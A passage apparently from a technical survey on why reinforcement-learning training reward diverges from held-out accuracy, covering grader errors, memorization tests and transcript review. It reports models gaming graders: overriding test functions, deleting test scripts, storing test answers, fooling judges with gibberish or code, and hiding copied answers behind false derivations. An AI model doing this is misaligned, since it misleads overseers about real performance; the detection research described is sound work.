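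The grader with the higher initial error rate did not always do more harm. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer could cause a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides, and therefore made more mistakes, caused only a plateau.

A grader's error rates can also change without any exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that, grading without a stored solution, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, perhaps because better models make more convincing mistakes. They also note that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of answers rather than from a policy in training.

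Old error rates can badly distort the result. Suppose the stronger grader again accepts 60% of answers, but its FPR has risen from 0.05 to 0.50 because it also accepts some of the policy's exploits. If the TPR is still 0.92, the true accuracy is (0.60 − 0.50)/(0.92 − 0.50), or about 24%, whereas the old FPR would give an estimate of 63%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar failure in practice. On a set of biology questions, one model was truly 4.8 points more accurate than another, but a judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33.0 points behind. The judge was much better at grading one model's answers than the other's, with a TPR − FPR of 0.38 versus 0.09. A policy before and after training can differ as much as two separate models.

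The safest approach is therefore to grade some of each checkpoint's own answers by hand. Fiedler had better results with a method called PPI++, which starts from those hand grades:

estimate = hand-graded accuracy + λ × (share the judge accepts among all answers − share it accepts among the hand-graded ones)

When the judge is poor, the weight λ is small, so the estimate relies mostly on the hand grades. On the biology questions, this method estimated a difference of about 14 points, which was in the right direction but still too large.

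### Blind spots that both graders share

An exploit that both graders accept creates no difference between their scores. If 30% of a policy's answers are exploits that the training grader accepts, and the stronger grader accepts 80% of those, re-grading shows a difference of only six percentage points.

Sometimes the graders share an error because of how the comparison is designed. In the study by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o received the stored solution and only had to decide whether the answer matched it. If the stored solution was wrong, as 12.8 was for the sail problem, GPT-4o would have accepted the same wrong answer as the training grader.

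Judging models have similar weaknesses. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o accepted answers consisting only of punctuation in up to 35% of cases. If GPT-4o made the same mistake in the maths study, the policy's true accuracy fell further than the re-graded score did.

A larger panel helps less than its size suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. For k judges with an average error correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent judges is

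k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The ten judges were therefore equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, making them equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the test items, whereas independent errors would have produced almost no such cases.

Choosing judges from different developers only partly solves this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer make more similar errors, but that more accurate models do too. Hossain and colleagues also found strong dependence among leading judges from different companies.

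A different type of check is more likely to catch what a judging model misses. A program can compute the exact answer, for example, or a person can read a sample of the answers that both graders accepted. If a person checks 100 of these answers, chosen at random, and finds none wrong, the share of wrong ones is probably below 3%, at 95% confidence. Without human grades, a result of zero failures from a judge can mean very little. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged no failures in a batch of conversations with a commercial agent. The correction formula can't recover the true failure rate from this, because a judge that misses every failure would produce the same result.

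### Testing a grader before training

Researchers can look for some exploits before training. Fuzzing finds software bugs by giving a program many awkward inputs, and *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to graders. A program alters answers in ways that might confuse a grader, such as adding a contradictory result or printing a program's expected output without computing it. A loose grader and a strict one then score every altered answer. Any answer that only the loose grader accepts is a possible exploit.

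Ray first tested graders with deliberate bugs. The maths grader accepted 83% of wrong answers, mainly because it accepted the right number anywhere in the text. Ray then added checks one at a time, which showed how much each one reduced that rate. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced it to 23%, checking for contradictory answers made no further difference, and tightening the numerical tolerance reduced it to zero.

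The method also revealed a possible problem in math-verify, the open-source checker that supplied the rules in the study by Huang and colleagues. Math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray had labeled wrong. All ten contained the right value in a sentence but did not mark it as the final answer. Accepting them is an error only if the task requires the final answer to be marked.

A stricter checker rejected all ten and accepted all 40 right answers. But it could parse only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for math-verify, so it might reject more right answers in less familiar formats. In another test, a checker rejected all 80 wrong answers only because it couldn't parse any of them. A low false positive rate is therefore weak evidence that a grader is accurate unless the grader also accepts right answers.

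Ray's tests used simple artificial tasks and involved no language model training, so they don't show which exploits a real policy would find. Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of trick answer on several judges and also trained policies against some of those judges. The table shows how often four kinds of trick succeeded.

| Judge | Misleading opening | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Instructions to the judge | Exploited in training |
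|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1.5-billion-parameter judge | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.8% | 5.3% | No |
| Fine-tuned version | 35.0% | 29.5% | 10.6% | 16.1% | Yes |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% | No |

The fuzzing test correctly identified xVerify as safe in this experiment, but it couldn't have predicted which of the other two judges the policy would exploit. The original judge accepted gibberish as correct about twice as often as the fine-tuned one, yet the policy used gibberish only against the fine-tuned judge. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the original judge and that a stronger policy might succeed. A failed fuzzing test is therefore a good reason to repair a grader, but it doesn't prove that an exploit caused the gap in a finished run.

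Fuzzing also tests only the tricks that someone thought to include, while re-grading can reveal an exploit nobody anticipated, as long as the stronger grader rejects it.

### Memorization and narrow fit

Re-grading can't distinguish memorization from narrow fit, because in both cases the policy's answers to the training problems are right. Suppose the training grader gives a policy 0.85 on the training problems, the stronger grader gives it 0.84, and accuracy on an outside benchmark is 0.40. If neither grader has a serious blind spot, exploits can explain almost none of this gap. Scoring the policy on fresh problems from the training source can separate memorization from the other causes. If that score is 0.45, memorization explains most of the gap, but if it is 0.82, most of the gap comes from narrow fit or a harder benchmark.

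## Comparing results problem by problem

Suppose a policy solves 80% of its training problems and 70% of similar new ones, and a stronger grader confirms both figures. The policy may have become slightly more reliable on every training problem, or it may have memorized the answers to one training problem in ten that it otherwise can't solve. Both explanations produce the same averages, so distinguishing between them requires scores for individual problems.

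The comparison pairs each training problem with a matched variant, a new problem that has different numbers but needs the same method. If i is the training problem and i′ is its variant, then

per-problem gap = success rate on i − success rate on i′

A variant of the question about how many divisors 360 has could ask about 720, which has 30. The number 504 would be a poor choice because, like 360, it has 24 divisors, so a policy that had memorized "24" would get it right. A variant requires the policy to produce a new answer, whereas the renaming test by Helff and colleagues regrades an existing one.

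Some variants are harder than the originals. Averaging over several variants reduces this problem, and subtracting the starting policy's gap removes differences in difficulty that stay constant during training. The best design is to write the pairs before training and randomly choose which problem in each pair joins the training set, so that the expected gap is zero if there is no memorization.

### The pattern behind each explanation

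| Explanation | Gap between training problems and variants | Where the gains appear |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Large for some problems, and larger after more visits | Problems the policy sometimes solved at the start |
| Narrow fit | Near zero with new numbers, but larger for less similar variants | Most problems of the training kind |
| General grader exploit | Near zero under the training grader | Problems with lenient checks |
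| Capacity limit | Depends on what the policy learns instead | Easy problems only |

A few large gaps suggest that the policy has stored answers, while many small gaps suggest that it has become more reliable on familiar problems, which also counts as memorization here. Either kind of gap should be larger for problems with more visits that produced both right and wrong answers. But the number of such visits depends on how hard a problem is for the policy, so a fair comparison needs problems with similar starting success rates.

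Testing for narrow fit requires a series of variants that differ more and more from the original problem. After the question about 720, the next could ask how many different rectangles 720 square tiles can form, which also requires counting the divisors of 720. Another could come from a different area of maths. The later variants may be harder, so the starting policy should attempt the whole series too.

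To test for exploits, researchers need to give each variant a check as lenient as the original problem's. If a programming task has three tests and its variant has a hundred, a gap can appear between them even when the training grader scores both. Researchers can measure leniency by submitting known wrong answers to each problem's check and seeing how many pass. An exploit should produce larger gains on lenient problems than on strict ones with the same starting success rate, and the stronger grader should reject most of the extra successes. An exploit that works on only one problem will still leave a gap under the training grader, even if the variant's check is equally lenient.

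If the policy's capacity is the limit, hard problems should stay unsolved throughout training. *GHPO* (2025) describes a training method that adds hints to problems the policy can't solve, and about 60% of problems still needed hints in the later stages. This is consistent with a capacity limit but doesn't establish one, because the policy might have been able to learn the hard problems from better examples.

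### How many answers each problem needs

If a policy solves a problem with probability p, its success rate over n sampled answers has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). At p = 0.5, this is 0.18 with eight answers and 0.06 with 64. A gap is the difference between two success rates, so its standard error is larger, about 0.25 with eight answers to each problem and 0.09 with 64.

Eight answers per problem are too few to identify individual memorized problems. Suppose a policy has a success rate of 0.5 on 1,000 training problems and on all their variants. With eight answers to each, about 38 training problems would by chance score at least 0.5 higher than their variants. With 64 answers to each, almost none would.

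The average gap needs far fewer answers, because errors on different problems mostly cancel out. Over 1,000 pairs, sampling eight answers adds a standard error of only 0.008. The spread of the gaps is also informative. If the observed gaps have a standard deviation of 0.30 and sampling accounts for 0.25, the true gaps have a standard deviation of

√(0.30² − 0.25²) ≈ 0.17

This spread would result if 3% of the problems had a gap of 1 and the rest had none. If every problem had the same small gap, the true spread would be zero. Researchers can therefore check for a few large gaps without knowing which problems have them. To find those problems, they can sample eight answers to every problem, then 64 new answers to each of the most suspicious ones.

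### Choosing problems by their training reward

The new answers are essential because of regression to the mean. If a problem's score is unusually high, luck probably explains part of it, so the next score will tend to be lower.

Suppose the policy's true success rates on 1,000 problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and someone selects the problems it solved in all eight of eight rollouts. About 111 problems qualify, and their average true success rate is 0.90. If the variants are equally difficult, the policy solves them 90% of the time. Comparing that with the perfect scores in the log gives a gap of 0.10 even without memorization. Using new answers to the selected training problems instead of the logged scores would remove this false gap, because the new answers would also average 0.90.

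A second bias remains even with new answers. Training problems with high true success rates are often easier than their variants, so selecting them favors the training side. One solution is to select pairs by the combined score of both problems, provided that the one used for training was chosen at random from each pair.

### Gains and losses behind a flat average

Held-out accuracy can stay flat while the policy starts solving some problems and stops solving others. *RLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on maths problems. Training reward rose for more than 700 steps, but accuracy on AIME 2024 stopped improving after about 140.

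One study sampled 32 answers to each validation problem at many checkpoints and compared every pair of checkpoints. A learning matrix records the share of problems that the later checkpoint solves but the earlier one doesn't, and a forgetting matrix records the share that the earlier checkpoint solves but the later one doesn't. The net change is learning minus forgetting, so gaining 20% of the problems and losing another 20% leaves average accuracy unchanged.

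Forgetting often exceeded 10% and reached 35% between distant checkpoints. The policy kept learning to solve new problems, but it eventually forgot old ones about as fast. Zeng, Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the original model on successful answers collected from several checkpoints and repeated the cycle. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 34.4%, compared with 31.5% for ordinary training, and pass@32 was 55.7%, compared with 48.3%. The policy had therefore lost some useful solutions during ordinary training.

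Chance can inflate both matrices. If a problem counts as solved when at least one of 32 answers is correct, one with a constant 3% success rate has a 62% chance of counting as solved at any given checkpoint. It has a 23% chance of counting as solved at one checkpoint and unsolved at a given later one, even though the policy hasn't changed.

Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, use success rates instead of a solved-or-unsolved label. For each problem, they record the starting success rate, the best so far and the current one. Averaged over problems,

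net gain = (best − start) − (best − current)

The first term is the attained gain and the second is the unrecovered loss. Noise raises both because it inflates the best score. If a problem's true success rate stays at 0.5 and is measured with eight answers at each of ten checkpoints, the average unrecovered loss is about 0.26.

Their main experiment compares two runs, so this bias is less of a concern. They fine-tuned the starting model on successful answers from reinforcement learning, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order caused more unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and subject. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in maths, the attained gain was 15.6 points and the unrecovered loss was 7.9 with the original order, compared with 14.0 and 3.6 with the shuffled order. Both runs used the same answers, so the order in which a policy is trained on its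 own successful answers can cause forgetting.

Policies also forget training problems. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) retested problems on which every rollout had been correct. In 269 of 1,275 retests (21%), the policy gave both right and wrong answers. That figure alone is weak evidence of forgetting, because a policy with a constant 97% success rate would get at least one of eight answers wrong about as often. More convincingly, they also ran a controlled comparison from the same checkpoint, putting mastered problems back into training either immediately or after a delay of 5 to 40 steps. The policy fell further behind on those problems as the delay increased.

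*Arctic-SWE* (2026) measured a larger loss in an agent that fixes software bugs. On tasks that the training program had retired before step 350, the average reward fell from about 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500. The training curve did not show this drop because it covered only tasks still in use. Part of the drop came from answers with an invalid format or no proper ending, which earned a reward of −1. On one of the three task collections, these answers rose from 0.25% to 2.3% of the total, enough to account for about 0.04 of the 0.10 drop.

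In *Agentic-OPD* (2026), the final checkpoint of each run solved 2,808 tasks in total across five kinds of agent work, but 4,553 tasks had each been solved by at least three checkpoints. Each checkpoint answered each task only once, so these counts include tasks that the policy solves only some of the time.

Forgetting can produce a gap between training and held-out problems even if the policy hasn't memorized any answers. Updates on other problems can make the policy worse at both. When a training problem comes up again, the policy's mistakes on it provide a learning signal that helps it recover, but held-out problems provide no such signal because the policy never trains on them.

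A small experiment fits this account. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) took 128 MATH-500 problems that a 7-billion-parameter model could solve some of the time. They included 64 in a training set of 640 and held out the other 64. Accuracy on the trained problems rose from 14.1% to 17.0%, and accuracy on the held-out ones fell from 13.2% to 8.8%. The gap grew from 0.9 to 8.2 points, more because of the held-out loss than the gain on trained problems. The result is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the final gap runs from 0.8 to 15.9 points.

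### Testing whether a problem was in the training set

These comparisons require a list of the training problems, which the developers of a released model may not publish. Researchers have therefore developed membership inference attacks, which test whether a model was trained on a particular problem. Researchers usually report an attack's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen training problem higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

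Tests for supervised learning check whether the model assigns an unusually high probability to a known text, but RLVR has no such target text. To measure how much this matters, Dai and colleagues used the probability of each problem's reference solution as the test. Its AUC was 0.66 after one epoch of supervised learning and 0.91 after two. After reinforcement learning with one or two visits to each problem, it was 0.49 in both cases.

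Reinforcement learning made the reference solutions less likely, but by almost the same amount for trained and held-out problems. The test therefore showed no difference between the two sets, even though the accuracy gap grew to 8.2 points in the same run.

Newer methods look for changes in the policy's own answers or internal activity. The table lists their AUCs, but these come from different models and problems, so they aren't a fair ranking of the methods.

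| Method | Sign of training | What the tester needs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral divergence | Success and answer probabilities have changed since before training | Both models, an answer check and labeled examples | 0.71–0.84 |
| Self-critique entropy | A second answer follows the same pattern of uncertainty as the first | Token probabilities | 0.43–0.58 |
| Convergence of sampled reasoning | Repeated answers are unusually similar | Sampled answers only | 0.57–0.80 |
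| Layer-wise representations | Internal activity reacts unusually to changes in the question | Access to the model's layers | 0.54–0.80 |

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce behavioral divergence in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*. They sample eight answers from the model before and after reinforcement learning. A classifier then uses the two success rates, along with measures of how much the answer probabilities changed, to predict whether a problem was used in training. The trained and unseen problems both came from the test split of the MATH collection, so a difference in source can't explain the result.

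An AUC of about 0.8 is too low to identify most training problems with confidence. At a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of unseen problems, the method finds 7% to 15% of the training problems. If a benchmark of 1,000 problems contained 50 training problems, the method would, at the lower rate, correctly flag about four of them and wrongly flag about one unseen problem.

The self-critique test takes the model's most likely answer to a problem, then asks the model for a different solution. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* that a model would have difficulty departing from a solution method that training had rewarded. The test measures entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, throughout both answers. The score is the similarity between the two entropy sequences, reduced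 if the answers differ in length.

Tao and colleagues report that this improves AUC by up to 30% over older methods. Later comparisons were less favorable. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), the source of the range in the table, reports an average AUC of 0.51 on eight models, four of them trained in the controlled settings that Tao and colleagues designed. *LaRA* reports 0.70 on one released model but 0.44 and 0.42 on two others.

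Zhang and colleagues instead measure how similar a model's repeated answers to a problem are. They count the edits needed to turn each answer into the most similar other answer, then average the smallest of these counts. A low average suggests that the model trained on the problem. The method's average AUC was 0.70.

For the four released models in that study, the trained problems came from the models' training data and the unseen ones came from competitions and other benchmarks, so the test may partly detect differences in difficulty or style. In the four controlled settings, both sets contained the same kind of logic problem and the AUC still ranged from 0.57 to 0.80, so differences in source can't explain the whole effect.

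*LaRA* rewrites a question to remove key information and measures how the activity in each layer changes. Its AUCs for separating trained from unseen problems were 0.80, 0.63 and 0.54 on three released models, with only 30 problems of each kind per model. At that sample size, the AUC from guessing has a standard error of about 0.075, so only the first result is clearly better than chance. The unseen problems all came from AIME 2026, so a difference in source could again be the cause.

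### Traces without harm

A membership test can show that a model trained on a problem, but not that the training did harm. The gibberish in the one-example experiment, for instance, was a trace of training that did not hurt the model's performance on other problems. Training can also leave a trace without raising reward. Liu and colleagues examined problems that the model never solved in their samples, before or after GRPO training, and their method still identified these as training problems with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.69.

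A missing trace is equally hard to interpret. On problems that the model always solved before and after training, the AUC was between 0.49 and 0.55, close to chance. Training had little left to change on those problems, so the test can't show whether the model saw them. The AUC was highest, between 0.77 and 0.94, for problems outside these two groups. The method can also flag generalization as exposure, since its false alarms were mostly easy unseen problems on which the model had improved.

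Liu and colleagues also found that the test became more accurate as the gap between training and held-out reward widened. This connects the traces to memorization across a whole run, but both also increase with training time. The per-problem gap is a more direct test of harm because it measures whether success carries over to a variant. If the trained policy solved the variant less often than the starting policy did, that would be evidence of damage. A high success rate on both the original problem and the variant would show that the policy had learned something reusable, even if training had left a trace.

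### Held-out problems seen in pretraining

Qwen models may have seen MATH-500 in pretraining, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* tested for this by giving models only the first 60% of each question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, while Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On the newer LiveMathBench, the Qwen model completed none of the questions and answered 2% correctly, so general mathematical skill can't explain its results on MATH-500.

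Memorized answers can hide much of the gap between training and held-out accuracy. Suppose a policy solves 85% of its training problems and 60% of new ones, a gap of 25 points. If it has memorized the answers to 40% of the held-out benchmark and solves 60% of the rest, its score is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60, or 76%, and the measured gap is only nine points. Subtracting the gap measured before reinforcement learning doesn't fully correct for this if the training makes memorized answers easier to retrieve.

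Newly generated problems avoid this difficulty. The study used a program to create random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of one length, with 300 others for validation. Few answers would exactly match the long decimal solutions, so the reward gave partial credit for close answers. Training with correct rewards steadily improved performance on both five-step and ten-step problems, and the model eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version. Training with random rewards, which had substantially raised the same model's MATH-500 score, gave no reliable improvement.

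The study attributes the difference to contamination, but arithmetic expressions also differ from competition problems in style and in how the grader scored them. Some of the MATH-500 gain came from learning the test's chat format, since the untrained model scored much higher without it. Matched variants of the MATH-500 problems would be a better control because they keep the originals' style and solution method. If the untrained model does much better on the originals than on the variants, contamination is likely. If that gap grows during reinforcement learning on other problems, training is probably making memorized answers easier to retrieve.

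## Reading the transcripts

Re-grading and per-problem comparison reduce each answer to a score. A transcript is the full text of an answer, including any written reasoning and tool use. Reading transcripts can show how the policy earned a reward and uncover exploits that nobody thought to test for.

A reader also adds information that the training program lacks. Moya and colleagues proved that a training log can't identify wrongly rewarded answers, even if it includes the policy's weights, probabilities and gradients. A reader can do better only by judging independently whether an answer is right, which means checking the working and not just how convincing the answer sounds.

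### Choosing what to read

A run of 1,000 steps with 128 rollouts each produces 128,000 transcripts, so researchers have to choose a sample. Four groups are useful:

- Rewarded answers that a stronger grader rejects, because exploits are most concentrated there.
- Answers to the same problems from just before and just after the two curves part, because they show what changed.
- Wrong answers to held-out problems, because a narrow fit or a capacity limit may be visible only there.
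- A random control group, because it shows how common each pattern is and may contain exploits that both graders accept.

Suppose 2% of all answers are exploits, and the two graders disagree on 10% of answers, including all the exploits. On average, twenty random answers would contain 0.4 exploits, while twenty disputed answers would contain four. But the exploit rate among disputed answers is 20%, so a random control group is needed to estimate the true rate. A control group of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one example of a pattern found in 5% of answers, and about a 40% chance for a pattern found in 1%.

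Readers can recognize a known exploit fairly consistently. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a judge's score plus a bonus for a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a particular phrase, so they knew what the exploit would be and could estimate when it began. The exploit appeared in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478.

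Five of the researchers then read 120 answers from four of these runs. Each run had ten answers from before the exploit began, ten from around when it began and ten from later. The researchers shuffled the answers, hid the step numbers and rewards, and rated the exploit in each answer as absent, weak or dominant. On average, two readers gave the same rating 85% of the time, and only one answer received both "absent" and "dominant". Agreement would probably be lower among readers who didn't know what to look for.

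Finding an unknown exploit requires comparing many points in the run. Wang, Hao and colleagues tested a monitoring model that read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. It missed the exploit in three of the six runs. An AI agent that chose which steps to read, compared them and counted suspicious patterns found the exploit in all six runs, and its estimates of when the exploit began were off by 20 steps on average.

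Some exploits look harmless in a single answer. For example, medical advice that ends by inviting the user to "feel free" to ask more questions is suspicious only if such endings become much more common during training. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints is also unreliable. In one trial, an agent that did little else placed the start of an exploit at step 631, although the exploit had begun around step 116.

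The agents were better at identifying when an exploit began than at describing it. One estimated the start of a self-praise exploit to within one step but described the exploit as a formatting template. A person should therefore check the answers an agent cites as evidence.

### What each explanation looks like

The table gives a typical transcript for each explanation, using the question about how many divisors 360 has.

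| Explanation | What the reader sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | An answer with no derivation, or one that doesn't follow from the working | The policy writes only "24" |
| Narrow fit | A fixed template, even where it doesn't apply | Asked how many divisors of 360 are even, the policy counts all of them and answers 24 instead of 18 |
| Grader exploit | An appeal to the grader, edited tests or several answers at once | The policy lists every number from 20 to 30 |
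| Capacity limit | An honest attempt that fails | The policy lists the divisors one by one, misses two and answers 22 |

Each of these patterns can have another cause. A capable model may count the divisors of 360 without writing out any steps, and an honest failure may reflect poor training instead of limited capacity. Gibberish is also ambiguous, since it appeared with correct answers in the one-example experiment, but a maths judge gave it undeserved rewards. Readers should therefore check whether the final answer is right and whether the pattern was already common before training.

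### Two exploits that reading reveals

Some exploits are obvious to anyone who reads the answers. In one experiment with programming problems from the website LeetCode, the function `run_tests()` checked each program. The prompt included the function's name but not the fact that a program could replace it by defining its own function with the same name. Before training, Qwen3-4B tried this in 0.09% of its answers. At that rate, about 21% of batches of 256 answers would contain at least one attempt.

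The model learned the exploit within 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, about 79% of its answers to evaluation problems failed the real tests and passed only the replacement test they included. Another 14% solved the problem correctly but still replaced the test. A model trained without the loophole produced neither kind of answer.

A stronger grader would accept the 14%, because those programs work, but someone reading the transcripts would notice the replaced test. This matters because a model can learn to replace tests before doing so reduces its accuracy. In some runs, the model first wrote correct programs that also replaced the test, and later wrote programs that only replaced the test.

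*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit against a judging model. The benchmark gives agents tasks in a simulated smartphone. For search tasks, such as finding the contact with whom the user has the most calendar events, the judging model compared the agent's final message with a reference answer. During reinforcement learning, the agent began to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which led the judge to accept wrong answers.

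In the published example, the agent's reasoning is unremarkable. The agent writes that it can now count the events for each contact. Its message to the user begins normally but turns into a long series of nested conditions and never names a contact. A reader would see the exploit immediately in the message but would miss it by looking only at the reasoning. Froger and colleagues added a check on the message's style, which stopped the exploit in later experiments. They do not report how often the exploit occurred.

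### Hidden tests, edited files and judging models

People can't read every transcript, so it is useful to know how well automatic methods can replace human reviewers. *EvilGenie* compares three such methods with human review on 154 hard programming problems. Each agent could edit every file in its folder, which contained the problem, the agent's program, some of the tests and the script that ran them. *EvilGenie* held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten.

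The tests were fair on 145 of the problems. The table shows how the researchers classified the submissions, with counts calculated from the published percentages. A heuristic program uses a shortcut, such as always returning 0 for large inputs, that works for many inputs but doesn't solve the whole problem.

| Classification | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
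| Honest and correct | 112 | 61 | 85 |
| Honest but incorrect | 31 | 51 | 54 |
| Stored test answers in the program | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Changed the tests | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Heuristic program | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Deleted the test script | 0 | 0 | 5 |

On the other nine problems, which had faulty tests, Codex stored test answers in its program in four cases, Claude Code in three and Gemini CLI in two.

The hidden tests flagged some legitimate programs and missed some heuristic ones. Across all 154 problems, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test: seven exploits, three heuristic programs and four legitimate attempts. The legitimate attempts each failed a single hidden test, three because they were too slow and one because it missed an unusual case. Three other heuristic programs, all by Claude Code, passed every visible and hidden test. Some programs with stored answers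 failed even the visible tests, so a search limited to successful programs would also miss some attempts to cheat.

The check for edited files found that Gemini had deleted or changed the test script, but it found no programs that had passed unfairly. Gemini deleted the script only after its program had passed, probably because it had learned to clean up its own files. In the one case where it changed the script, its program also passed the original version. Both behaviors are worth reporting, but neither would explain a gap between training reward and accuracy.

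Judging models did better. They read the problem and the final program, then classified the program as an exploit, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. On problems with fair tests, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no mistakes, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. On those with faulty tests, GPT-5 raised two false alarms and missed two exploits, although most of these cases were debatable. *EvilGenie* concludes that judges are highly effective when the tests are fair and that hidden tests add little.

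This conclusion rests on only 12 true cases among 308 submissions by Codex and Claude Code. GPT-5 missed two of the 12, or 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 48%. The true miss rate could also be higher, because people mainly reviewed submissions that at least one automatic method had flagged, so an exploit that every method missed would usually count as legitimate.

The judges also had the fairly easy task of recognizing short programs that contain stored test answers. In the LeetCode experiment, a cheaper judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified 67% of a held-out sample correctly but only about 50% of answers during training. It caught 85% to 95% of the exploits, so most of its mistakes were false alarms. It had difficulty with long answers, misleading comments in the code and tests that could never fail. A judging model is therefore better suited to choosing transcripts for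 people to read than to replacing them.

### Exploits behind plausible reasoning

The main objection to reading transcripts is that a policy can use an exploit and still write a plausible derivation. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, call this implicit reward hacking. They trained models on maths problems whose prompts contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. The models learned to copy the number without mentioning it.

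One problem was to count the ways to arrange seven books on a shelf under certain conditions, and the correct answer is 48. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48. The product is 96, so the model reached the right answer through a false calculation. A reader who only skimmed the argument would miss the mistake.

In another experiment, the grader accepted any negative number. The model worked through the problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of its final answer. A judging model that looked for suspicious reasoning did badly because the reasoning contained almost no sign of the exploit. But the problem asked for a number of arrangements, which can't be negative, so a reader could still notice the exploit in the final answer.

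Two tests can reveal a hidden shortcut without relying on the written reasoning. The first replaces the correct hint with a wrong one. If the model then fails, its original success depended on the hint. Researchers can run this test only if they know where the hint is.

The second test cuts the reasoning off at several points and makes the model answer immediately. A model that copies a hint can earn the reward after very little reasoning, while one that works out the answer usually needs most of its reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept, and flag an answer if the area under this curve exceeds the untrained model's average.

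In one maths experiment, the truncation test had an F1 score of nearly 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a judging model that read the full reasoning. The F1 score measures a detector's accuracy by combining the share of exploits it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. In a similar experiment with programming problems, the truncation test scored 0.6 and the judging model scored less than 0.1.

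The truncation test can show that the written reasoning was unnecessary, but not why, which limits its use in explaining a gap. A policy that has memorized an answer can also give it when its reasoning is cut short, as can one for which the problem is easy. Replacing the hint with a wrong one helps identify memorization, because a wrong hint should not affect a policy that has memorized the right answer.

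Visible reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of what models do. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) warns that models able to control their reasoning can reveal less in it, even without being trained to evade a monitor.

### Gradient fingerprints

Another approach looks for differences inside the model. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, start from the gradient of an answer, which gives the direction of the weight change that would make the answer more likely. They expect copied and derived answers to produce different gradients even when the texts look similar. The method has four steps:

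1. Select the five layers where the model's internal representation changes most, and attach a small add-on to each.
2. Calculate the gradient of each answer for these add-ons only, and compress it to 1,024 numbers. This is the answer's fingerprint.
3. Divide the fingerprints into two groups of similar ones.
4. Read the 16 most typical answers in each group, and decide which group contains more exploits.

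The last step supplies the outside judgment that the proof by Moya and colleagues requires. In these experiments, GPT-5.3 read the transcripts in place of a human expert.

The table gives approximate F1 scores at checkpoints where exploits were present but not yet dominant. The maths scores for the other two methods are their highest at early checkpoints.

| Task | Gradient fingerprints | Truncation test | Judge reading the reasoning |
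|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Programming | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Maths | 0.67–0.77 | up to 0.53 | up to 0.43 |

The method failed once exploits dominated. In maths, its F1 score fell from 0.77 at step 5 to 0.16 at step 20, when about 92% of answers were exploits. The grouping method tends to produce groups of similar size, so it splits the exploits between them. Researchers should therefore use it on policies from around the point where training reward and held-out accuracy diverge, not only on the final one.

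The fingerprints also helped choose answers for further training. Wang, Pham and colleagues took a policy that had partly learned the maths exploit and fine-tuned it on correct answers that the method classed as honest. Its true accuracy rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% after fine-tuning on randomly chosen correct answers.

The comparison may understate how well reading the transcripts works. The judges were Qwen models with 72 or 32 billion parameters, and a stronger reader might have found more. GPT-5 produced the reference labels for the logic puzzles by reading the reasoning and marking correct answers that had faulty arguments, so the signs were visible in the text. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions rather than learned exploits.

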